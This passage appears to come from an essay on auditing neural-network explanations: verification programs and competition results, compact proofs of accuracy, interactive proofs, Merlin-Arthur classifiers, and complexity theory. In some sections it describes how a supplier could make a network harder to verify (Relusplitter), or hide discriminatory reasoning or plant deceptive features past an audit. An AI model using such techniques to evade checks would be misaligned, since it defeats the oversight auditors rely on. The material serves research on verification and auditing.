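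The same experiment produced some evidence about the smallest possible faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest group that meets this requirement is therefore a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and some of the circuits found by the greedy search were exactly that size. The 34 neurons form 6,579 groups of up to three, so each image took thousands of queries.

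### Certifying subsets of input features

The same programs can check whether a given subset of input features is robust sufficient, meaning that changes of up to ε in the other features never alter the predicted class. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) writes this check as a single query.

The supplier's search takes longer because it needs one query per feature. To find a subset without superfluous features, it starts from the complete input and tries to free each feature in turn. For a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 1,024 queries, or about 13 hours if each takes 45 seconds. Bassan and colleagues write that this is why such methods remain limited to fairly small models. These models are similar in scale to those in the circuit experiments, for which Hadad and colleagues took their TaxiNet network from VeriX, a 2023 program that certifies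 input subsets, and their traffic-sign network from a 2025 study of the same kind.

Finding a smallest subset can take exponentially many queries. Bassan and colleagues avoid this for neural additive models, in which a separate small network turns each feature into a number and the model adds the numbers. As with a perceptron, a feature's worst value does not depend on the other features, but it can lie anywhere in the feature's range because the small network's output may rise and fall several times.

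Bassan and colleagues' method narrows down each feature's lowest contribution by repeatedly using a verification program to check whether the contribution always stays above some number. It stops once the estimates are precise enough to rank the features by how far each could push the total towards a different decision. A binary search over the ranking then finds a smallest sufficient subset, in about 10 steps for 1,000 features. They report that the method was faster than earlier ones and gave smaller subsets, although the earlier methods were designed only to leave out superfluous features, not to find a smallest subset.

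People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled points. In one of the paper's examples, one feature's curve drops sharply between the sampled points, far enough to reverse a positive decision. The plots miss this drop, so only one other feature appears able to count against the decision, and holding that feature's value fixed seems enough to guarantee the decision.

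### The largest networks and regions

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track of the 2026 competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its success rate on problems an auditor might bring could differ, because the competitors vote on which sets of problems enter the main track, and the people who propose them choose networks and regions with current programs in mind.

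| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | All states of the system within fixed bounds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image |
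| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image |

VGGNet16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition. The organisers set 18 problems on it and allowed six hours for all of them.

The programs cover something like a network's whole domain only when the network has a handful of input variables. For image networks, they cover the immediate surroundings of a single picture. Hadad and colleagues' circuits are each certified as faithful only around three pictures. A supplier's claim that a circuit recognises dogs is about all pictures of dogs, and nobody knows how to describe that set as ranges of pixel values.

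Exact verification programs still can't solve some problems, even for small regions and networks trained to make robustness provable. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. On one of the six, it left 14% unanswered.

A supplier could also make a network harder to check on purpose. Li and Nguyen contributed problems generated by Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Relusplitter takes units that are always on or always off in the region, like B in the loan example, and makes them on for some inputs in the region and off for others, so the verification program can no longer settle them without splitting. Li and Nguyen built it to make old test problems challenging again, but it would work just as well for a developer who wants to make an audit harder.

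Exact verification is much further behind for transformers. The networks in the vision-transformer set were deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Gemma-2-2b, the model in Sun's study of addition, has about 26,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers. Transformers are also harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations than simple ReLU networks, and the program has to bound all of them.

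The competition does have a set of language problems, called safeNLP, but the verification programs check only a small classifier, not the language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier, a separate network with 128 inner units, classifies the sentence from 30 numbers. The region they check is the smallest box that contains a set of automatically generated rewordings of a sentence, so other rewordings may lie outside it.

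For a language model, even defining the region is hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces, and the texts on which a circuit should work don't form a box. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, on working towards verifying large GPT models. The competition does not yet offer an example of an exact check on a language model or a circuit within one.

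### Errors in the programs

Verification programs have bugs too. An auditor can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong report that a claim holds is much harder to detect. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had 1 such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, had none.

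These counts may miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They notice a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. Two sets of problems are meant to help. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. The other consists of 100 random logical formulas converted into ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proofs. Some assignment makes the formula true in 50 of them, and no assignment does in the other 50.

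Some programs also report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox does this when it finds no violation among the points it samples, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An auditor who receives a certified circuit therefore needs to know which program certified it and in which mode.

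Rounding is another source of doubt. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds every result. If an output is very close to the permitted limit, whether it violates the condition can depend on the software and the order of operations. The organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they don't let a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 overrule another program's proof.

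Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require programs to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds. An auditor could then check the proof without trusting the program.

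## Can the supplier be asked to prove the explanation?

The proof a verification program writes can be very long. If the program splits a claim into a million cases, the proof has to cover all of them, and checking it may take nearly as long as running the program again. An auditor would rather have a certificate whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

### Why some true explanations have no short certificate

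Checking that a circuit matches its network on every input is coNP-complete, and so is checking that a subset is sufficient. So unless NP = coNP, some true explanations of each kind have no short proof in any proof system.

Giving the supplier more computing power doesn't help. A supplier who has tried every input knows that the circuit is faithful but may still have no short proof to give an auditor. The auditor therefore can't treat a missing proof as evidence that an explanation is false.

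Knowing how a network works can still make a short proof possible, as it did for the proof that the loan network refuses everyone without an income. The methods below try to make more use of such knowledge, or to replace the written certificate with something else.

### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a small transformer to prove a minimum accuracy for it. They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no perceptron. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models answer 99.92% of them correctly on average.

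A proof consists of a program and an argument. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. An auditor needs to check the argument only once and can then run the program on any model of the same design. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The simplest program tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

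Shorter proofs are possible because of the explanation that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention on it by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers has little effect.

One proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average over the four numbers. In the input 17, 5, 40, 23, for example, the last number has a special role because the model gives its answer at that position. Gross and colleagues show that the model is right on this input if it is right on every sequence that has 40 as its maximum, ends in 23 and contains at most one of 17 and 5. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the maximum, the last number and one other number. It assumes the worst order for each combination and reuses intermediate results, which reduces the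 proof to about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations.

Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The program can then treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for that group, so it only has to check combinations of two numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Try all inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
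| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without adjusting for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Attention simplified to a single pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what is left over | 2²² | 28.4% |

The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because the program computes a worst case for each part of the model separately, even if the worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part adds 10 − y to a score and another adds y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but the first part is lowest when y = 10 and the second when y = 0, so adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before they take the minimums. The fourth row of the table shows the result without this adjustment.

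The program also has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take the most harmful values instead of zeros or averages. This can greatly lower the accuracy the program can prove, even if the unexplained parts are small. The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. This product is very close to a single simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one, so simplifying it introduces little error. If the program instead simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proven accuracy is useless. In practice the errors don't combine this way, but Gross and colleagues know no short argument that rules it out. They suspect that for many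 networks no such argument exists that a person could understand.

These proofs certify the model's accuracy, which is a fact about its behaviour. The programs that Hadad and colleagues used certify that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the network, whether or not that output is right. A compact proof gives no such guarantee about the explanation used to construct it. However, among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better bounds for models that fit the explanation more closely, so the bound is indirectly related to how well the explanation fits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

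### Grading competing explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this kind of grading to compare conflicting explanations. Their networks have one layer of inner units and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Other researchers had already published two explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that builds on both.

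Their program receives the network's weights and an explanation that assigns a role to each unit. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. It calculates how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this distance. On those inputs, the real network must also be right.

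The explanation implies that the idealised network has the same margin on every input, so the second step needs only one run.

The program never relies on the explanation being true, so an auditor can accept the explanation from anyone. If a supplier assigns the wrong roles, the idealised network will be far from the real one and the proven accuracy will drop, but it can't rise above the true accuracy.

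Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all inputs, and the saving would grow with the number of rearrangements. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but for about half it could prove only that accuracy was at least 0%. Wu and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that 45 of the networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. For the other 55, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%.

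One of the older explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't think this refutes it, because its observations about individual units are correct but it leaves open how the units work together. They may also have been too pessimistic when they translated it into a program. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high bound is strong evidence for one.

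Experiments that intervene on a network have the opposite weakness. The researchers who proposed this explanation tested it by changing parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the explanation cannot be right, and the results again supported the explanation.

On the inputs that Wu and colleagues' program counts, the idealised and real networks both give the right answer. The program therefore shows that the two networks agree on those inputs, as well as that the real one is accurate. This is close to faithfulness, although it concerns a replacement network rather than a circuit. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits.

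A network's accuracy does not determine its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an example from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The experimenters copied the activations of a few units from one run into another and checked whether the output followed the copied activations. Between two points in one network's training, the smallest set of units that passed this test shrank from four to three, while accuracy stayed at about 100%. A proof of accuracy would not reveal this change. The paper instead offers statistical certificates about the mechanism. When every candidate set was exactly on the borderline, 1.4% of 50,000 audits produced a false claim, below the permitted 5%.

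### Extending compact proofs to larger networks

The models of Gross and colleagues have no perceptron layers, which are harder to summarise because of their ReLU units. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to summarise these layers for one arithmetic task. Their transformers add two numbers between 0 and 58, starting again from 0 after 58. According to their explanation, the perceptron layer approximates the area under a curve. Each of its 512 units contributes one rectangle, and the exact area is largest for the right answer.

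This turns a question about the network into one about how well rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle can have only a small error. The program can read the rectangles' positions and widths from the weights and use them to bound the total error, without running the layer on all 3,481 inputs. The result applies only to this layer's output, not to the accuracy of the whole transformer.

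For each of these tasks, people had to work out an explanation and then write a proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate writing the proof. A crosscoder is a program that learns to describe the activations in all layers of a model as combinations of features from one shared list. A proof can compare the model with this description layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the error before it times the most that the layer can magnify a difference, plus the error that the description adds at that layer.

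Errors can grow quickly under this rule. If every layer can double a difference, an error in the first of 12 layers may be 2,048 times as large after the last. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the paper gives useful bounds for single perceptron layers but none for the whole model. It describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

Much of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at the same time. In an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 10% of a perceptron layer's performance. When the crosscoder was trained with a penalty on such overlaps, the same procedure preserved about 60%. The penalty makes the description easier to check, but anyone writing a proof would still have to assume the worst case for the remaining 40%.

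### Accepting structure as evidence

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with unexplained errors by replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, formulated a conjecture about when this is possible in 2023 and published it in 2025 as the "computational no-coincidence conjecture".

The conjecture is about reversible logic circuits, which are built from gates such as NOT and are not parts of a neural network. In a reversible circuit, every output comes from exactly one input. Such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

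For a random circuit, this would be an enormous coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, which turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

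ARC conjectures that there is always a reason of this kind and that someone can write it down briefly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a reversible circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string does

Without the 1% of exceptions, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. We can show this by converting any logic circuit D that takes n bits and returns a single bit into a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips all bits of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z = 0 then leads to an output with z = 0 exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never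 returns 1. (ARC's post reverses this last condition.) A verifier that never accepted a circuit without the property would therefore give short certificates for a coNP-hard problem.

ARC's verifier is allowed to make mistakes, and the post explains why this is necessary. Suppose a reversible circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no recognisable pattern. By the same kind of estimate as before, it has property P with a probability of about 37%. If it does, the only structure anyone can point to is that the first n bits stay the same. The verifier must accept this as sufficient, so it will also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

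An accepted advice string would therefore show that a circuit has a structure that makes property P plausible, but would not prove that the circuit has P. The 1% limit on mistakes applies only to random circuits, so a supplier could try to design a circuit that is one of the exceptions.

This standard, which only requires a verifier to reject most random cases, may also give an auditor nothing beyond sampling when used to check faithfulness. ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but dropped it partly because a verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. The claim that a circuit agrees with a neural network on every input has the same form.

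The main argument for the conjecture is an intuition that ARC takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if they could not prove it. ARC similarly expects something about a trained network's structure to explain why it performs far better than a random one, since this would otherwise be a huge coincidence. The explanations ARC is looking for need not be understandable to people. They are meant to let programs estimate the risk of rare failures or detect when a network produces an output for an unusual reason.

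ARC reports that some researchers share the intuition and others don't, and that a clever verifier based on sampling might make the present version trivial, as happened with the first version. The conjecture will be hard to prove or disprove. ARC thinks that, if true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a disproof would imply NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP.

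That post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, and shows that it may imply much more than it seems to. Among circuits without property P, the verifier might wrongly accept 1%. A fast procedure can translate every circuit into a second one that lacks the property exactly when the first is in that 1%. The new verifier needs advice for both circuits. If the first circuit has the property, both pass. If the first was wrongly accepted, the new verifier accepts it only if the original verifier also wrongly accepts the second.

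If at least half of the wrongly accepted circuits fail the second time, the error falls from 1% to 0.5% or less, and after 14 such rounds it is below one in a million. This assumes that some fixed share fails in each round, which the post calls Reduction-Regularity. The author finds the assumption reasonable, but one commenter saw no reason why it should hold.

The stronger version is harder to believe than the original, which is some evidence against the original. But each round makes the advice longer and the verifier slower, possibly exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The same commenter found the stronger version plausible if the advice length and running time grow that much. If they grew slowly instead, the permitted error could become too small to include even one circuit. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and one of its proposers thinks NP = coNP is unlikely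 to follow so easily.

### Random questions

A written certificate has to convince every reader in the same way, but in an interactive proof the auditor asks questions that depend on random choices, and the supplier has to answer each one without knowing the next. This lets an auditor with little computing power check claims for which no short certificate is known.

The formula "(p and q) or (not p and r) or (not r)" shows how this works. It is false under one of the eight assignments. Suppose the supplier wants to prove this number without having the auditor try all eight. They first turn the formula into arithmetic by writing "x and y" as x × y and "not x" as 1 − x. Unit U₆, which is 1 when the formula is false, becomes

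U₆ = (1 − pq) × (1 − (1 − p)r) × r.

The supplier claims that the sum of U₆ over all assignments is 1. The auditor checks this as follows:

1. The supplier adds up U₆ over all values of q and r and sends the result as an expression in p, which is 2p − p². The auditor confirms that its values at p = 0 and p = 1 add up to 1.
2. The auditor picks a random number for p, say 5. The expression then equals −15. The supplier fixes p = 5, adds up over r and sends 5 − 25q. Its values at q = 0 and q = 1 are 5 and −20, which add up to −15 as they should.
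3. The auditor picks q = 3, which gives −70. The supplier sends −14r − 56r², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −70.
4. The auditor picks r = 2, which gives −252, and calculates U₆ directly for p = 5, q = 3 and r = 2. The result is also −252, so the auditor accepts.

A supplier who falsely claims that the formula is valid must first claim that the sum is 0. The true expression 2p − p² doesn't fit this sum, so the supplier must send a different one. Two different expressions of this kind are equal for at most two values of p. If the auditor picks p at random from a billion numbers, the chance of picking one of these values is at most two in a billion. If the auditor picks any other number, the supplier has to defend another false value, and the same thing happens in the next round. In the last step, the auditor calculates the true value without help and sees that the supplier's value is false.

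With 60 variables, the auditor needs 60 such rounds and one calculation of U₆. (In practice, the calculations use remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.) This confirms the exact number of counterexamples, apart from a tiny chance of error. For a circuit in a network built from a formula, it would establish that the explanation itself is true.

The supplier has to do most of the work. Its first message requires summing U₆ over all values of the other 59 variables, which is about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ terms. The auditor only wants to know whether there is a counterexample, but the protocol requires the supplier to count them, which is #P-hard. Even if a SAT solver proves within seconds that there are none, the supplier still can't answer the auditor's questions, because the answers are sums at values such as p = 5, which have no meaning in the formula.

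Larger formulas also need extra rounds to keep the expressions short. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which tests language-model agents on such tasks, includes a logic circuit with 44 variables and only 195 gates that takes 990 rounds. Each of the 2²¹ ways to set its first 21 variables leaves a different problem, so a supplier who works through the variables in this order can't save time by merging identical cases.

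### Classifiers that have to show their evidence

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use interaction in a way that requires much less of the supplier. They build a new classifier from three programs, called Arthur, Merlin and Morgana, rather than explain an existing network. Arthur receives only a small part of each input, such as a few pixels, and either names a class or answers "Don't know". Merlin receives the whole input and selects the part that should lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana selects a part that should lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which of them made the selection.

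Morgana prevents one kind of cheating by Merlin and Arthur. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could show Arthur a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither piece is evidence for either class. But Morgana could then show him the sky from a picture of a boat, and he would answer "island". To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to select parts that occur in only one class.

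Two rates describe how well this works, and an auditor can measure both on test data. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to get a wrong class out of Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the precision of Merlin's selections. The precision of a feature is the probability that a random input containing it belongs to the same class as the input from which Merlin selected it. If Merlin fails in at most a share ε_c of cases in each class and Morgana succeeds in at most ε_s, then for two equally common classes

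average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s), where k = κ/α.

The number α measures how successful Morgana is compared with Merlin at finding the same features. The number κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, measures how much more the features cluster in one class than in the other.

When features cluster in a few pictures, Merlin and Arthur can succeed with features that are uninformative on their own. Suppose one class contains six pictures with a single fruit each, all different, and one picture with six different fish. The other class contains six pictures with one of these fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so seeing one of them doesn't help identify the class. Merlin and Arthur can still agree that fruit stands for the first class and fish for the second. This works on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can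 fool Arthur only on the other two. Here κ is 6. With more kinds of fruit and fish, completeness and soundness both approach 100%, while the precision stays at 50%.

If both failure rates are 5% and α is 1, the formula guarantees a precision of 90% for κ = 1 and 71% for κ = 6. For κ = 20 it guarantees only 44%, which is worse than a coin toss. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of features in an input, but if any set of pixels can be a feature, that number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They therefore assume moderate bounds on κ and α, and acknowledge that nobody can currently confirm that these hold for a given dataset.

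In their tests on handwritten digits, the bound was always below the measured precision, as expected if the assumption holds. It was close to the measured precision for large selections of pixels and far below it for small ones. The assumption about α is easier to meet when there are few features. For census data with 14 features per person, Morgana can search all 3,432 sets of seven.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tried to make the classifier hide discrimination. They trained it on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, this stopped working. Merlin showed the person's sex under a moderate penalty but not under a high one, where accuracy fell to 45%, about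 chance level. The data excluded marital status and relationship, which Merlin could otherwise use as substitutes for sex.

The method certifies that the features Merlin shows are informative about the class, on average and for the data the auditor tested. This is weaker than sufficiency, which allows no exceptions. Merlin also sees the whole input, and the method doesn't certify how Merlin chooses features from it. But Arthur sees only the selected features, so Arthur's decision is based on them.

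Computational hardness might make up for some of the uncertainty about κ. A supplier who controls both Merlin and Arthur could exploit a large κ only by finding a suitable set of features, such as the fruit and fish. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves that finding the most deceptive selection is NP-hard.

The proof builds a dataset from a graph. Each point becomes an input outside the class, and each line becomes two inputs inside the class, with two features to choose from. One feature occurs only in these two inputs, so it indicates the class perfectly. The other also occurs in the two outside inputs that represent the line's endpoints, so its precision is only 50%. Arthur has to accept whatever features Merlin uses and may be fooled on at most k outside inputs. Merlin can therefore use the uninformative feature only for lines whose endpoints are both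 among some k points. For k = 3, he can use it for three lines if the graph contains a triangle and at most two if it doesn't. Finding the most deceptive selection therefore requires finding the k points with the most lines among them, which is hard.

Wäldchen also shows, under a further conjecture about random graphs, that no fast method can guarantee deception within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the maximum, where m is the number of possible features. For a million features, this factor is only about 5.6, so the result does not rule out a fast method that always reaches a sixth of the maximum. Wäldchen stresses that the result concerns worst cases and does not exclude deception in practice. Training a good classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely do it. A supplier who assembles the dataset could even plant a set of features like the fruit and fish, and would not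 need to search for one.

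## Do the hardness results apply to trained networks?

Wäldchen's warning about worst cases applies to every hardness result on checking explanations. The proofs build networks from formulas and graphs, and these are not the networks people use to read scans or assess loans. A trained network instead gets its weights from many small adjustments that reduce its errors on data. A critic can therefore accept the theorems and still expect checking to be easy for the networks people use.

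Experience with other hard problems supports the critic. SAT is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle many large formulas, and the best verification program solved 94% of the main-track problems in the 2026 competition. These successes are consistent with the theorems, which only rule out a method that is fast on every instance, and an auditor doesn't need one.

### The evidence from trained networks

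Adolfi and colleagues conclude that worst-case analysis gives a realistic picture of how hard circuit problems are in trained networks. They accept that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes these problems easier, but argue that the evidence so far is against it, since common discovery methods often return circuits that are unfaithful outside the test data or contain unnecessary parts. They add that researchers would have to characterise any such structure before they could design reliable methods around it.

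This evidence is fairly weak. A method may fail because the problem is hard or because the method is bad. Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit without an exponential search and without making the circuit less faithful. The experiments are also mostly about finding circuits. The best evidence on checking them favours the critic, at least for small networks and small regions. When Hadad and colleagues ran a verification program on finished circuits, only 1% to 5% of the queries timed out.

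Adolfi and colleagues also argue that there are limits to how well any heuristic can do. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time method solves their hard problems correctly on all but a small number of instances of each size. This doesn't rule out a method that errs on only one instance in a million, which most auditors would be very glad to have. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible instances of 1,000 bits, so such a method would still make about 10²⁹⁵ errors at that size.

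Finding a small circuit can be hard even if the network is shallow and its weights are small. In the reduction from CLIQUE, the network has only four layers (including input and output), a single input unit, and no weight larger than 1. Adolfi and colleagues show that keeping all these quantities small, along with the size of the circuit, is not enough to make the search fixed-parameter tractable.

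Redundancy is a more promising candidate, since a faithful circuit is easier to find when a network has many of them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the possible 40-unit circuits in a network of 1,000 units is faithful. A supplier who tries circuits at random will need about 1,000 attempts. But the network then has more than 10⁶⁸ faithful circuits of that size, and each is a possible explanation of the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy makes circuits easier to find but harder to tell apart. Redundancy is also little help to an auditor, because the existence of other faithful circuits doesn't help to confirm that the supplied one is faithful on every input.

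### Structure that does make checking easy

Claims about which features guarantee an approval are easy to check in the loan network because none of its weights is negative, which anyone can confirm by looking at them. Ordinary training, though, produces both positive and negative weights. If a developer forbids negative weights, the network can't learn that debts count against an applicant unless someone recodes that feature first.

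*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies this kind of structure for a related claim, that a system does not need one of its inputs. The claim is true if the remaining inputs still determine the system's decision in every permitted case. Simas proves that checking it is coNP-complete when the auditor receives the system as a compact logic circuit, even if there are only two possible actions. The check can take polynomial time if the supplier also provides suitable structure, such as a way to split the calculation into small overlapping parts or a proof that the inputs are interchangeable. Finding and validating that structure takes additional work.

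One of Simas's examples is a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible brightness values. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but the tree has only 121 leaves, each covering a box of inputs that all get the same prediction. An auditor can check whether the tree needs a block by looking for two boxes with different predictions that overlap on all the other blocks, which takes at most 7,260 comparisons.

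In a ReLU network, the on-off patterns of the units correspond to the leaves, but there can be exponentially many of them. If a trained network used only a few thousand patterns on the inputs a claim covers, and someone could list them all, an auditor could check the claim one pattern at a time. Researchers have found other helpful structure in individual tiny models, such as the attention pattern that Gross and colleagues used in their shortest proofs. Nobody has identified a property that trained networks generally share and that makes their explanations easy to check.

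### What the theorems cover

The circuit theorems of Adolfi and colleagues cover a specific setting:

- The network is a multilayer perceptron with ReLU units.
- The components are single units.
- The final output is yes or no.
- The circuit's output must equal the network's exactly.
- The results describe how the work grows as networks get larger.

Adolfi and colleagues proved their results for perceptrons, but they expect the results to bear on circuits of single units in transformers too, because transformers contain perceptrons. A method that worked quickly for every transformer would also have to work quickly for those in which attention contributes nothing and the perceptron layers do all the computation.

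The choice of components matters more. GPT-2 small has only 156 components if each attention head and each perceptron layer counts as one. For one text, an auditor could test every way of removing up to three of them with about 633,000 runs, which takes about ten minutes at a thousand runs per second. The same test on single units would take far too many runs to be practical. But larger components don't help if the claim covers all inputs, because the proof with the always-on unit needs only one component outside the circuit.

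When outputs are continuous, an auditor can accept a small difference between circuit and network, but no tolerance fixed in advance removes the worst-case difficulty. The always-on construction covers every tolerance below 1, and multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by 100 extends it to every tolerance below 100. Simas finds the same for removing inputs, where the hardness proofs still hold if we accept any action that scores less than 1 below the best.

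On a particular trained network, a tolerance can still save a lot of work. With a tolerance of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the verification program in the loan example could have stopped after computing its straight-line bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. Adolfi and colleagues list approximation of the output as a direction for future research, so the theory doesn't yet cover when a tolerance makes checking easy.

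### Checking only realistic inputs

Another objection is that the theorems require an explanation to hold for inputs that never occur. For example, a few pixels may determine a decision tree's output for every picture of a 0 or a 1. But they are not a sufficient subset if the output can change when the other pixels take values never found in pictures of digits, such as values that form part of a cat, even if the tree is only meant to classify digits.

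Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints between features can also produce a very large number of redundant sufficient subsets. They define three new kinds of explanation that respect these constraints.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that checking only realistic inputs can take much more work than checking all inputs, even though there are fewer of them. In their setup, a second model, the detector, decides which inputs are realistic. A subset is sufficient if every completion that the detector accepts gets the original output. The auditor therefore has to reason about two models, and the task is at least as hard as the same task for the detector alone.

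To see why, suppose a decision tree approves only one applicant. The supplier claims that any realistic applicant with the same income and savings would also be approved. Since the tree refuses everyone else, the claim is true only if the detector rejects every other applicant with that income and savings as unrealistic. If the detector is a neural network, checking this is coNP-complete, even though the tree is trivial.

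The effect is large for simple models. This table gives some of the results that Amir and colleagues report for a neural network as detector:

| Model and task | All inputs | Only inputs the detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron: is there a sufficient subset of at most k features? | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram: the same question | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram: how many completions change the output? | P | #P-complete |

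If the model is a multilayer perceptron, adding a detector that is also a multilayer perceptron doesn't change the problem's complexity class. One network can combine the two, so the problem is as hard in the worst case as explaining a single network.

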